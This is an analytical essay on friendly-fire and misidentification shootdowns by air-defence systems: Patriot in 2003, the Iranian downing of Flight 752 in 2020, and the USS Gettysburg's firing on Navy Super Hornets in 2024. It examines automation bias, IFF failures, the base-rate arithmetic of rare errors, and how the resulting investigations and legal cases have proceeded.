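In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, home of the air-defence branch, complained of operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation" and asked for an explanation. Hawley's team responded with a causal model that begins decades before the shootdowns. McCarthy's reanalysis of the Tornado shootdown, which used CAST, also tried to explain it through the wider organisation.

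The model begins with what Hawley calls "undisciplined automation". Engineers automate a task without enough thought for the operators, who are left with whatever the machine cannot handle. Patriot's designers and testers paid little attention to what those leftover tasks were, whether an operator could do them, or how to train for them. They also did not work out how reliable the machine and its crew would be together. When Patriot entered service in the early 1980s, crews operated it mostly by hand. Each upgrade automated more of the work, and by 2003 the crew's main job was to supervise the computer. The Army changed its training, procedures and staffing much less.

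A series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's automatic engagement logic sometimes misclassified tracks. Later software did not fully correct the problem, and operator training and battle procedures did not cover it. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, such as artificial intelligence and ways to recognise aircraft that do not answer IFF. Meanwhile, the Army assumed that operators would catch the errors, and nobody tested whether they could.

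Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War then made the faults easier to ignore. It gave the branch great confidence in automatic mode, although Hawley also heard anecdotal reports of Patriot nearly engaging friendly aircraft. The branch came to value "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", and its crews still believed that the software would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

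Poor training and staffing removed the remaining safeguard. Units practised set routines and mistook performing them well for readiness to fight. The Army cut training after 1991, and its usual assignment practices put inexperienced people in key posts at the batteries and the battalion. An operator with that background had no reason to doubt the missile symbol and lacked the skill to check it. The model ends with automation bias, which Hawley also calls unwarranted trust.

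Hawley had written down much of the model before the shootdowns, which is an advantage over most explanations of accidents. In 1992 he drafted a paper warning about automated air defence, and a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The misclassifications in earlier tests are also evidence independent of his opinions. However, he had argued against automatic mode for years, and Vane's question assumed that the shootdowns had become almost inevitable. The same software, training and culture were also in place during the nine engagements of real missiles. The model therefore explains why mistakes of this kind were likely, but not why they happened on those two nights rather than others.

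Excessive trust in the machine explains the Tornado shootdown better than the Hornet shootdown. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted the system's label and fired. By 2 April, when the Hornet was shot down, commanders distrusted the system enough to put its launchers on standby, and the tactical director apparently did not mean to fire yet. The immediate failure was confusion about the firing mode. Better training could have prevented that too, but a crew can confuse firing modes without trusting the machine too much.

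### The arithmetic of rare errors

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets, so 18 per cent were mistaken. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft), so there was one mistaken engagement for every 20,500 sorties. The same two errors make Patriot look dangerously unreliable when divided by engagements and remarkably reliable when divided by sorties.

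The difference comes from the base rate. Let *F* be the number of friendly sorties, *p* the chance that any one of them leads to a mistaken engagement, and *M* the number of real missiles that the batteries engage. The expected share of engagements that are mistaken is

*Fp* / (*Fp* + *M*)

With 41,000 sorties, a chance of 1 in 20,500 and nine missiles, this gives 2 / (2 + 9), or 18 per cent. Had Iraq fired more missiles, the same system with the same rate of error would have looked much better:

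| Real missiles engaged | Mistaken engagements | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 90 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

With only nine enemy missiles to engage, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about 1 in 450,000 friendly sorties to keep mistaken engagements to 1 per cent of the total. Its actual error rate was 22 times higher. This is why the Defense Science Board thought the system was poorly suited to the war. In an attack by hundreds of missiles, a crew that fires at every missile symbol is nearly always right and has no time to check. In Iraq, checking was far more valuable because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

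The board also considered how many times fire units could have observed friendly aircraft. If each of the roughly 60 units had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and two mistakes would be a rate of less than one per million. No unit could observe every flight, but a radar that follows an aircraft has many chances to mislabel it, and the board put the possible observations "in the millions". A test with a few thousand tracks could easily miss an error that rare.

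These figures depend on assumptions that make Patriot look safer than it was. The rate per sortie counts every flight, but many were not exposed to a battery that could fire. If only a quarter of the flights came within range, the rate was about 1 in 5,000. The 41,000 sorties also cover 30 days, but batteries were no longer free to fire after the Hornet's loss, about two weeks in. If the flights were spread evenly, around 19,000 came before that point, and the rate was closer to 1 in 10,000.

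Two events are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if every sortie carried the same independent risk, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk per sortie would run from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. The interval for the share of engagements that were mistaken would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The two shootdowns were not really independent, because the second followed a change in procedure that the first had caused. The count also leaves out any false labels that did not lead to a launch, and investigators would learn the most about how often the software was wrong from those near misses.

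US crews engaged ten tracks as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were ballistic missiles. The only track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is weak evidence, but it supports the RAF board's complaint that the anti-radiation missile category was too broad. A general instruction to trust or distrust the system would have missed this difference between the two labels.

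### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, first responded to the Hornet's loss by barring them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission. Hawley wrote that the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight", and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The restriction ended the mistaken engagements at the risk of letting a real missile through. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

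For the longer term, the Defense Science Board and Hawley's team both wanted operators to control engagements and to practise on confusing situations without being briefed beforehand. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, defined the aim as "positive human control", meaning that operators decide whether to shoot by conscious reasoning rather than by accepting the machine's recommendation. A similar requirement had existed in law for years without a clear definition. In Hawley's experience, developers and commanders claimed to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

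The Army's main attempt to put the recommendations into practice was a new version of Patriot's software, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), and a fire coordination centre at each battalion. The centre would take over firing decisions from the small crews in the batteries' control vans, because the air defence branch had implicitly accepted that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement alone. It resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. The Vincennes had such a room too, so more people and screens did not guarantee that mistaken engagements would be avoided. The designers had to show that the centre gave its staff a better picture of the situation and that they could still decide in time.

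A Patriot unit trained for the operational test of PDB-6 from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, and Hawley's team evaluated the human side. The soldiers completed their scheduled training but did not reach the required standard. During the test, crews again fired on simulated friendly aircraft. The conditions that had led to such errors in Iraq were "all-too-frequent", as the system dropped tracks or matched them wrongly and units lost their network connections. The Army's own evaluators concluded that PDB-6 required more of operators than training to the existing standard provided.

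The crews were poorly prepared, so nobody could tell how many of the errors came from the software, the new arrangement or the people. Hawley also saw the organisers script events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which would tend to make the system look better than it was. The test is therefore good evidence that the problem persisted, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the fire coordination centre was a good idea.

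Hawley's team then came under heavy pressure to support a conditional release of the software, on the promise that someone would fix the problems later. The formal request for release mostly ignored the failures in training and human performance, partly for bureaucratic reasons. When a test exposes a hardware or software fault, the programme manager must submit a plan to correct it, and the Army's evaluator checks progress. But the evaluator could not demand such a plan from the commands responsible for training, so no one was responsible for correcting problems such as an operator's inability to interpret a display.

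By 2017, Hawley reported, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had increased oversight of firing decisions. Instructors used situations like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the system's labels. But the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they had mastered the job. When later tests departed from the script, errors like those in Iraq still occurred. The present rule that crews engage aircraft only in manual mode would not by itself have protected either jet, because in both cases the software had reported a missile.

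The Defense Science Board's other demand was to find and fix the fault in Mode 4. Its members heard a briefing in February 2004 on the planned replacement, Mode 5, which testers approved eight years later. But if the Tornado's power supply had failed, the aircraft would not have replied in Mode 5 either. The commander who reviewed the RAF board's work addressed such a failure more directly, recommending that a controller test every aircraft's IFF by challenge and reply after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning work for every kind of failure.

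Patriot batteries were back in combat in 2026, during the war with Iran. On the war's third day, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". These losses probably don't belong on Patriot's record, because Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible.

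In the clearest Patriot failure of that war, the system missed an attacker. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger missile defence, an Iranian F-5 built in the 1960s flew too low for the Patriot radar to detect and bombed Camp Buehring in Kuwait. Changing the software's labels or the firing rules would therefore not have helped. The group also blames poor coordination between the Army and the Air Force for the loss of an E-3 on the ground in Saudi Arabia, from a fleet that had already shrunk to 16. In 2003, an E-3 had correctly identified the Hornets as friendly.

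## Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. According to Iran, the launcher's direction system was wrong by about 105 degrees, so the departing jet appeared to be coming from Iraq. Iran has not released the launcher's recordings, so outsiders can judge whether this explanation is plausible but cannot check most of it. After the Vincennes shootdown, by contrast, the US Navy published data from the ship's tapes that contradicted the crew's account.

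### The launcher and the airport

On 3 January 2020, a US drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran retaliated at about 2 a.m. on 8 January by firing about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops. It expected a counterattack and put its air defences on their highest alert.

The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) describes what happened next. Its forensic team of public servants used Iran's reports, public videos and classified intelligence. The IRGC had placed a Russian-made Tor-M1 west of Tehran, near the flight paths of Imam Khomeini International Airport. The Tor-M1 is a vehicle-mounted missile system with its own radars, a crew of three or four and a range of 12 to 16 km.

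Iran kept the airport open. Its military had rated the risk of mistaking a departing airliner for an enemy as "low", and its only precaution was to approve each departure itself. Flight 752 received approval at 5:55 a.m., so some part of the military knew that an airliner was about to leave, but Iran has not shown whether anyone told the launcher's crew.

| Tehran time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
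| 04:54 | The launcher moves 100 metres and loses its alignment | Iran's account |
| 05:00–05:39 | Four airliners take off | Flight records |
| 06:07 | The launcher goes from standby to operation | Iran's account |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off | Flight records |
| 06:13:56 | The operator judges the jet to be a threat | Iran's account |
| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report it to a coordination centre | Iran's account |
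| 06:14:39 | The operator fires without permission | Iran's account; video shows the launch |
| 06:14:56 | A missile explodes near the jet | Cockpit voice recorder |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires again | Iran's account; video shows the launch |
| 06:18:23 | The jet crashes | Iran's account; video shows the impact |

The IRGC's aerospace commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to the times in Iran's own final report, 43 seconds passed between the operator's judgement and the first launch, and the operator waited 20 seconds for an answer from the centre. The operator then had another 30 seconds before firing the second missile. Experts told the Canadian team that the operator could probably have kept either missile from hitting the jet by cutting the missile's radar guidance.

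### How a departing jet appeared to come from Iraq

A radar measures the direction of an echo relative to the vehicle that carries it. To turn this into a compass bearing, the launcher's computer needs to know which way the vehicle is facing. If the stored direction of north is wrong, every bearing on the display is wrong by the same amount:

displayed bearing = true bearing + 105°

Bearings run clockwise from north, and anything over 360 starts again from zero. The airport lay to the south-east of the launcher. Suppose that the jet was at exactly 135 degrees and flying straight towards the launcher:

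| | True | Displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing of the jet from the launcher | 135° (south-east) | 240° (roughly south-west) |
| Direction of flight | 315° (north-west) | 60° (roughly north-east) |
| Distance, speed and height | Correct | Correct |

The display showed the jet coming from the direction of Iraq and heading roughly towards Tehran. The Canadian team also concluded that it would have appeared in the south-west, so the 105-degree error must have been clockwise. An anticlockwise error would have put the jet at 30 degrees, in the north-north-east, where nobody was expecting an American attack.

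The same error could have affected where the crew were looking, because air-defence crews often watch an assigned sector. A crew told to watch the south-west, towards Iraq, would have set the display to about 240 degrees but would actually have been watching the airport. The Canadian team thought this might have led the operator to fixate on targets in that sector.

The misalignment cannot fully explain the mistake, because it affected only the jet's apparent direction. The jet was still climbing, as airliners do after take-off and incoming cruise missiles normally do not. The Canadian team could not establish how precisely this launcher showed height, so the climb may have been hard to see.

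The crew may have had other ways to identify the jet. Its transponder was working, but Russian IFF equipment may use a different radio band from civil transponders, and it is unknown whether this launcher had IFF. The Tor-M1 also has a camera that might have shown the jet's flashing lights in the dark. The best way was to call a headquarters that knew which flights were leaving. Iran's final report describes the operator's actions but not what the rest of the crew were doing.

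### Was the launcher on standby?

The Canadian team accepted that the launcher was probably misaligned but doubted Iran's account of how and when this happened. A launcher that drives 100 metres under its own power does not normally need realigning. It is more likely to lose its alignment if the crew switch it off and move it on a trailer. The crew may have done this when they brought it to the site around midnight, but the team could not confirm that either.

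The team also found it hard to believe that a launcher on the highest alert had spent more than an hour on standby, usually with the radar off. In Iran's version, the radar came on at 6:07, after the four earlier flights had gone, and Flight 752 was the first departing airliner that the crew saw on the misaligned display. If the launcher was operating throughout, the four earlier flights would also have seemed to come from Iraq. The crew should have asked headquarters about them, and headquarters should have noticed that their positions were off by 105 degrees. The team concluded that headquarters had "very likely" missed many chances to correct the launcher or take it out of action.

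That conclusion is reasonable but rests mostly on how an alert unit ought to behave. The team published no record of any such conversation. The conclusion also has to account for why the crew let four airliners pass and fired at the next one. Perhaps headquarters identified the earlier flights, and the crew could not reach headquarters about Flight 752. Iran's version explains the difference more simply, but only if the launcher was on standby. The launcher's recordings could probably settle the question. Iran's report gives times to the second and mentions a recorded signal from the second missile, so some data exist.

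The account of the failed call to the coordination centre is equally uncertain. According to Iran, the centre's recordings contain no message from the operator. If so, no message arrived, but the operator may or may not have tried to send one. Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or an overloaded network caused the failure. Tehran's military prosecutor found no solid evidence of interference, and the Canadian team thought overload was more likely. But an overloaded network should have affected other launchers too, and Iran has not reported that it did.

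The team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without permission, and no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down an airliner.

### Iran investigates itself

For three days, Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit the jet. Civil authorities had an eyewitness report almost immediately from the pilot of an incoming Iranian airliner, who told the control tower about seeing missiles. Within hours of the crash, bulldozers were at work on the site. On 9 January, Canada said publicly that it had intelligence of a missile strike, and a video of a missile exploding near the jet appeared online. But the next day Ali Abedzadeh, the head of Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, said he was "certain" that no missile had struck the jet. Iran admitted responsibility hours later.

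Annex 13 gave Iran the right to lead the civil investigation because the jet had crashed there. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, part of Abedzadeh's organisation, led it. Annex 13 requires an investigating body to be independent of the aviation authorities, and the Canadian team concluded that the board was not.

Ukraine, which had registered and operated the aircraft, could appoint an accredited representative and comment on the draft report. Canada had lost 55 citizens but could appoint only an expert, who had access to some factual information. *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021) gives the account of Canada's Transportation Safety Board, which Fox chaired. Iran let the board's investigators do more than the rules required, including spending six days in Tehran and attending the reading of the flight recorders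 in Paris. But they could not listen to the cockpit recording or work directly with the flight data, and they saw the draft report only because Ukraine took them on as technical advisers.

NBAAI's *Ukraine submitted comments to Draft Final Report on PS752 flight accident investigation* (2021) announced that Ukraine's investigators had sent Iran their comments within the 60 days allowed and expected Iran to include them in full. The investigators still could not obtain the launcher's data.

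Iran published five reports, the final one in March 2021. Their recorder data show that the jet was working properly and on its approved course until the explosion, and the Canadian team found no reason to doubt the times Iran gave. But Iran's investigators treated military activity as outside their remit and left it to the armed forces. They therefore relied on the IRGC's account of the launcher and did not examine the crew's training, their supervision or the failure of the military approval system.

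Fox and Van Themsche called Iran's scenario plausible but said that Iran had provided no evidence for it. They rejected the argument that Annex 13 excludes military activity. Their criticism was more precise than that of the Canadian ministers, who said that the report had "no hard facts or evidence", as quoted in the Government of Canada's *Canada confirms receipt of Iran's Accident Investigation Final Report* (2021). The report had facts about the aircraft, but very few verifiable ones about the people who fired at it. Ukraine called the report a "cynical attempt" to hide the true causes, according to AFP's *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet absolves armed forces* (2021). Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine expresses its position on Iran's report* adds that Ukraine's representative told ICAO that the report did not meet the requirements of the Chicago Convention.

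The Canadian team worked for a government that was preparing a claim against Iran. It had no access to witnesses or the launcher, and readers cannot check its classified sources. Its findings are most persuasive where they agree with Iran's account or rest on public video.

### Iran's defence of its decisions

Iran argued that keeping the airport open had been reasonable. It had managed civil flights safely during its eight-year war with Iraq, and said it would have stopped departures if fighting had broken out. In its final report, Iran also put some responsibility on Ukraine International Airlines, saying the airline should have followed news from the region on social media and adjusted its plans. But Iran had issued no warning to airlines before the flight left. The United States issued a warning at 3:40 a.m., but it applied only to American airlines, and Ukraine was not on the distribution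 list.

Iran's military repeated its risk assessment after the shootdown, this time including the chain of errors at the launcher. It again concluded that Flight 752 had been safe to fly and needed no further protection. This conclusion is the weakest part of Iran's defence, because one of the ten airliners that took off that morning had been mistaken for a missile and the only precaution had failed. The military also treated Tehran differently from western Iran without a convincing reason. Iran had cleared four air routes in the west because there would be too little time to divert aircraft during an American attack, but there would also have been too little time to divert a jet climbing out of Tehran.

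Iran says it has since taken steps to prevent another shootdown, but it has not described them in enough detail for anyone to judge whether they would work.

### Trials and international cases

Iran first announced charges against six people. By June 2020, three were in detention and three were on bail. A military prosecutor later said ten officials had been indicted but did not name them or publish the evidence. In April 2023, Iran's judiciary announced that a military court had sentenced the launcher's commander to 13 years in prison and nine others to between one and three years. The convictions did not lead to the release of the launcher's recordings.

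Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are pursuing Iran in two international cases. They brought one to the International Court of Justice in July 2023 under the 1971 Montreal Convention, which requires states to prevent and punish attacks on civil aircraft. The court's *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020* (2025) records that in January 2025 Iran challenged the court's jurisdiction and the admissibility of the case. The four states replied in May 2025, according to PS752 Justice, a site that tracks the proceedings for the victims' families.

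The other case began at ICAO in January 2024. The four states accuse Iran of breaking Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Iran's application, published by the International Court of Justice (2025), records their complaint that Iran refused to negotiate and maintained that all matters concerning the shootdown had been resolved. Babel's *UIA Flight PS752 Crash. Iran appeals court decision to consider case* reports that Iran also argued its forces had been in a "state of heightened combat readiness" because they expected an American attack.

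On 17 March 2025, ICAO's governing council rejected Iran's objection and accepted jurisdiction, according to the UK Government's *PS752* (2025). Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice a month later, pausing the ICAO case. Global Affairs Canada (2026) announced that the four states filed their response to the appeal on 27 March 2026. The latest step listed in the International Court of Justice's *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* is an extension of the deadlines for another round of written arguments. Both cases are still about jurisdiction, and neither has addressed whether Iran is liable.

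## USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets that were about to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed group that controls much of Yemen. The first missile destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other jet. The equipment on the Vincennes, also an Aegis cruiser, had tracked the airliner correctly. On the Gettysburg, however, equipment faults left the crew with less evidence that the jets were friendly, and people on both the cruiser and the carrier failed to use the evidence they still had.

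Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group (a carrier and its escorts), oversaw the command investigation. The Navy published a redacted version of the report on 4 December 2025, along with reports on three other mishaps involving the Truman.

### The night of 21 December

The investigators recorded times in Zulu, the military name for Greenwich Mean Time. *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, by Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, draws a detailed timeline from their report. Marine Corps Times adds the outage and the events aboard the carrier.

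| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | Fighters take off to defend the ships |
| 17:11 | An E-2D radar aircraft takes off |
| 18:15 | The Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16 |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft take off for Yemen |
| 18:21 | The E-2D reports three possible cruise missiles |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons; the E-2D tracks eight more threats |
| Just after 21:00 | Link 16 returns; two ships each fire at an incoming missile |
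| By 21:51 | The strike aircraft are back on the carrier |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 or 23:25 | It fires at the first jet |
| About 40 seconds later | It fires at the second jet |
| Almost 23:30 | The carrier's duty officer has still not ordered a ceasefire |

Yemen is three hours ahead of GMT, so the launches took place at about 2:25 a.m. local time on 22 December, which is why some accounts date the shootdown to the 21st and others to the 22nd. Press reports also disagree about the hour. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) treats 11:25 p.m. as local time, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives "shortly before 2 a.m." The GMT times are more reliable because they come from the investigation. The remaining one-minute difference may be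 the time between the cruiser's radio announcement and the launch.

Marine Corps Times gives the report's length as 152 pages, while RNA Media's *US Navy Friendly-Fire Shootdown In Red Sea Exposes Deep Strain* (2025) describes a 600-page investigation. The larger figure may cover all four reports the Navy released that day.

### How the checks failed

The strike that evening was the group's first against the Houthis, who responded with drones and missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to object. His crew was in charge of the group's air and missile defence but had only a few printed slides from the briefing. According to Shukla, these left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances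 at which fighters and ships should hand over targets.

By the time the two jets approached, the Gettysburg's watch believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. The strike aircraft had, but tankers, defending fighters and the E-2D were still flying. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* describes the two jets as returning from airstrikes, but TWZ reports that the first was a tanker that had recently refuelled the second. TWZ's account would help explain the mistake, because a crew who knew that the strike was over could easily assume that all flying had ended.

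The watch thought no friendly aircraft were still in the air, so a missing IFF reply also looked like strong evidence of an enemy.

Both jets had Mode 5 transponders, but the cruiser's IFF equipment was unreliable. Sailors whom TWZ quotes from the report said the display sometimes showed out-of-date replies or no Mode 5 replies at all, and the system sometimes failed to match replies with tracks from the network that combines several units' radar data. Shukla writes that the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown. Five more occurred in the last five hours, roughly twice that rate. The crew reset the equipment each time but did not tell the carrier.

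Various people knew parts of the problem. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system the cruiser used to share tracks and identities with other units. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. When they saw two unknown contacts, they had no reason to suspect their equipment.

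The Navy's definition of an equipment "casualty" may have discouraged reporting. As Shukla quotes it, the term covers a defect that the crew cannot correct within 48 hours. A fault that disappears after every reset would never meet that definition, however often it returned. But the group's standing orders required fully working IFF on every US ship, so the crew should have reported the failures anyway.

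The cruiser should have received the jets' own position reports over Link 16. The long outage had ended more than two hours before the launches, so it cannot by itself explain why the jets still appeared as unknown. The investigators also listed a separate problem with the position reports, so the cruiser may have been connected to the network without receiving or displaying them.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a different explanation in early 2025, before the report came out. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he wrote that the destroyed jet had reportedly not been transmitting on Link 16, which would put this fault in the aircraft and not on the ship. Shukla says the defending fighters and strike aircraft had working links when they took off, but a link could have failed later.

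TWZ reports that the crew also had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before they fired, because one of the cruiser's helicopters was coming in to land. The E-2D might have filled the gap, but it was having trouble with its own radar. When the Gettysburg detected the two jets at 23:23, its crew therefore probably had little track history to show where they had come from. According to Eyer, an operator had received a valid IFF reply from the first jet before the gap in coverage, and the crew mislabelled the jet as a missile when it reappeared on radar.

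Eyer also describes an automatic safeguard. Before a launch, Aegis challenges the target by IFF and blocks the missile if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. But this safeguard needs the same equipment as the operator's display, so one fault can disable both.

A designer who treats such checks as independent can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose three checks each fail on one night in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together on one night in 1,000. If a single fault causes all three failures, they happen together on one night in ten, 100 times as often. Citing unnamed sources, Eyer wrote that IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic-warfare messages were all getting stuck in one Aegis program. A Navy official later confirmed that the IFF problem involved software. At NORAD, by contrast, the direct feeds from satellites and radars bypassed the faulty computers.

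### Two missiles in 40 seconds

The first jet was flying at 300 knots and descending through 2,000 feet, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second was five nautical miles behind, at 5,000 feet. Common anti-ship cruise missiles fly much lower and at nearly twice the first jet's speed. The published accounts do not give the speeds and heights the operators saw, but The Washington Times reports that they should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly.

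Hodges, his tactical action officer and the officer in charge of anti-air warfare made the decision together, in self-defence. The cruiser's crew announced over the radio that they were engaging a track. The group operated under "command by negation", which lets a subordinate commander act unless a superior says no. The rule saves time against a real missile, but it means that silence from the carrier counts as consent even if nobody there has checked the target.

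The first sign of trouble on the carrier came when the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the cruiser had called a cruise missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the duty officer who monitored the battle for the admiral, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

Both missiles had left the ship within the first minute, so that delay did not cause either launch. To prevent the second launch, someone on the carrier would have had to recognise the error, order a ceasefire and get the cruiser to obey within about 40 seconds. The investigators found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. That standard is demanding, especially since TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. It is more reasonable if the admiral's staff already knew from the carrier's approach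 controllers that the jets were about to land.

The silence after the second launch mainly endangered a third Super Hornet. Marine Corps Times reports that the Gettysburg targeted this jet but did not fire, while Task & Purpose says only that the ship tracked it. The cruiser's helicopter was also at risk. Nobody had warned its pilots about the first launch, which dazzled them as they approached the deck wearing night-vision goggles. The ship's crew then fired the second missile while the helicopter was still close by.

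The second jet's crew saw that missile turn towards them. They considered ejecting, but the pilot accelerated and waited. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them after its motor burned out.

### The verdict on the captain

The investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. In their view, Hodges had low situational awareness and his team could not help him regain it, but he could have understood and dealt with the equipment faults and the crew's weak skills.

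The report also spreads responsibility more widely. Task & Purpose quotes a finding that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough. Business Insider reports that fatigue may have contributed. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote when he signed off on the investigation into his own forces that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency.

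Lack of practice together was part of that risk. The Gettysburg had operated with its group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. Shukla quotes a figure of 23 per cent of flying days over the first three months, and Marine Corps Times reports the cruiser and carrier spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. These figures measure different things, but all suggest that the cruiser's crew had few chances to see how the air wing's jets returned to the carrier. A member of the group's staff told investigators that their joint training at sea had lasted only two days, too short for them to try something, see it fail and try again.

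The verdict fits the technical findings only in part. The faults explain why the jets appeared as "unknown", but people still had to decide that they were missiles. A crew who knew that their IFF was failing about once an hour would have had good reason to disregard a missing reply and look for other evidence, so their ignorance of the fault was at least as dangerous as the fault. The criticism of Hodges is fair on this point, because as captain and air-defence commander he was responsible for making sure that the people on watch knew about such failures.

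The investigators' finding is less convincing as a judgement of the minute or so in which Hodges decided. They measured his decision against the "totality of information available" to him, which may include facts that his operators had but never told him. They also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. This standard can show what a well-informed captain should have done, but readers who take it as a description of what Hodges knew risk hindsight bias. A fairer test would put other qualified captains through a reconstruction without telling them about the IFF fault.

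Navy officials who briefed reporters made the technical side look more important. One said the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". More than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting, so the Gettysburg's mistake could mean that other crews coped better with the same fault. It could also be chance, since a rare error might appear on only one ship. Counts of near misses on the other ships would help show which explanation is right. At least one allied ship had made a similar error in the same waters. In February 2024, according to Business Insider, a German warship fired at an American drone by mistake and missed because of a technical malfunction.

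The Navy's summary gives a narrower explanation than the report. In the summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributed the shootdown to a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion. It did not mention equipment, or that crews on other ships had reason to distrust their IFF.

### Repairs and redactions

A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies in Aegis. The money covered more than the IFF fault, and officials said work on the software was still under way. The Navy also began 15 combat training initiatives, led by its surface-warfare development centre. Neither the spending nor the training shows whether a crew would now notice a failing IFF system. The number of failures per day before and after the software changes would be better evidence.

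The public version of the report omits the names of those responsible, any punishments and many of the conclusions. A senior official said that accountability ranged from making sailors requalify for their posts to procedures under military law, but added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Kirk Lippold, a retired commander who was captain of USS Cole when al-Qaida attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers needed to know the root causes and who was held accountable.

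The public record does not establish that Hodges lost his command because of the shootdown. Several outlets note that the Navy "relieved" him in January 2025, which can sound like a dismissal, but the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes an ordinary handover. Hodges had commanded the ship since February 2023, which The Washington Times describes as a standard two-year tour.

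The military was also slow to disclose the near miss. US Central Command's first statement mentioned only one jet, and the public learned of the second from a source who spoke to Fox News, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg nearly shot down a second friendly fighter jet*. A third party later posted the pilot's account of the ejection on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent a recurrence.

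### Two losses in 2026

A Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably involved in the loss of the three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. Tabnak's *سقوط F-۱۶ آمریکایی در تنگه هرمز، آتش خودی باعث شد!*, an Iranian news report published that December, still described the fighter's involvement as possible. It says The Washington Post had reviewed images consistent with the fighter's involvement in the loss of at least one of the jets.

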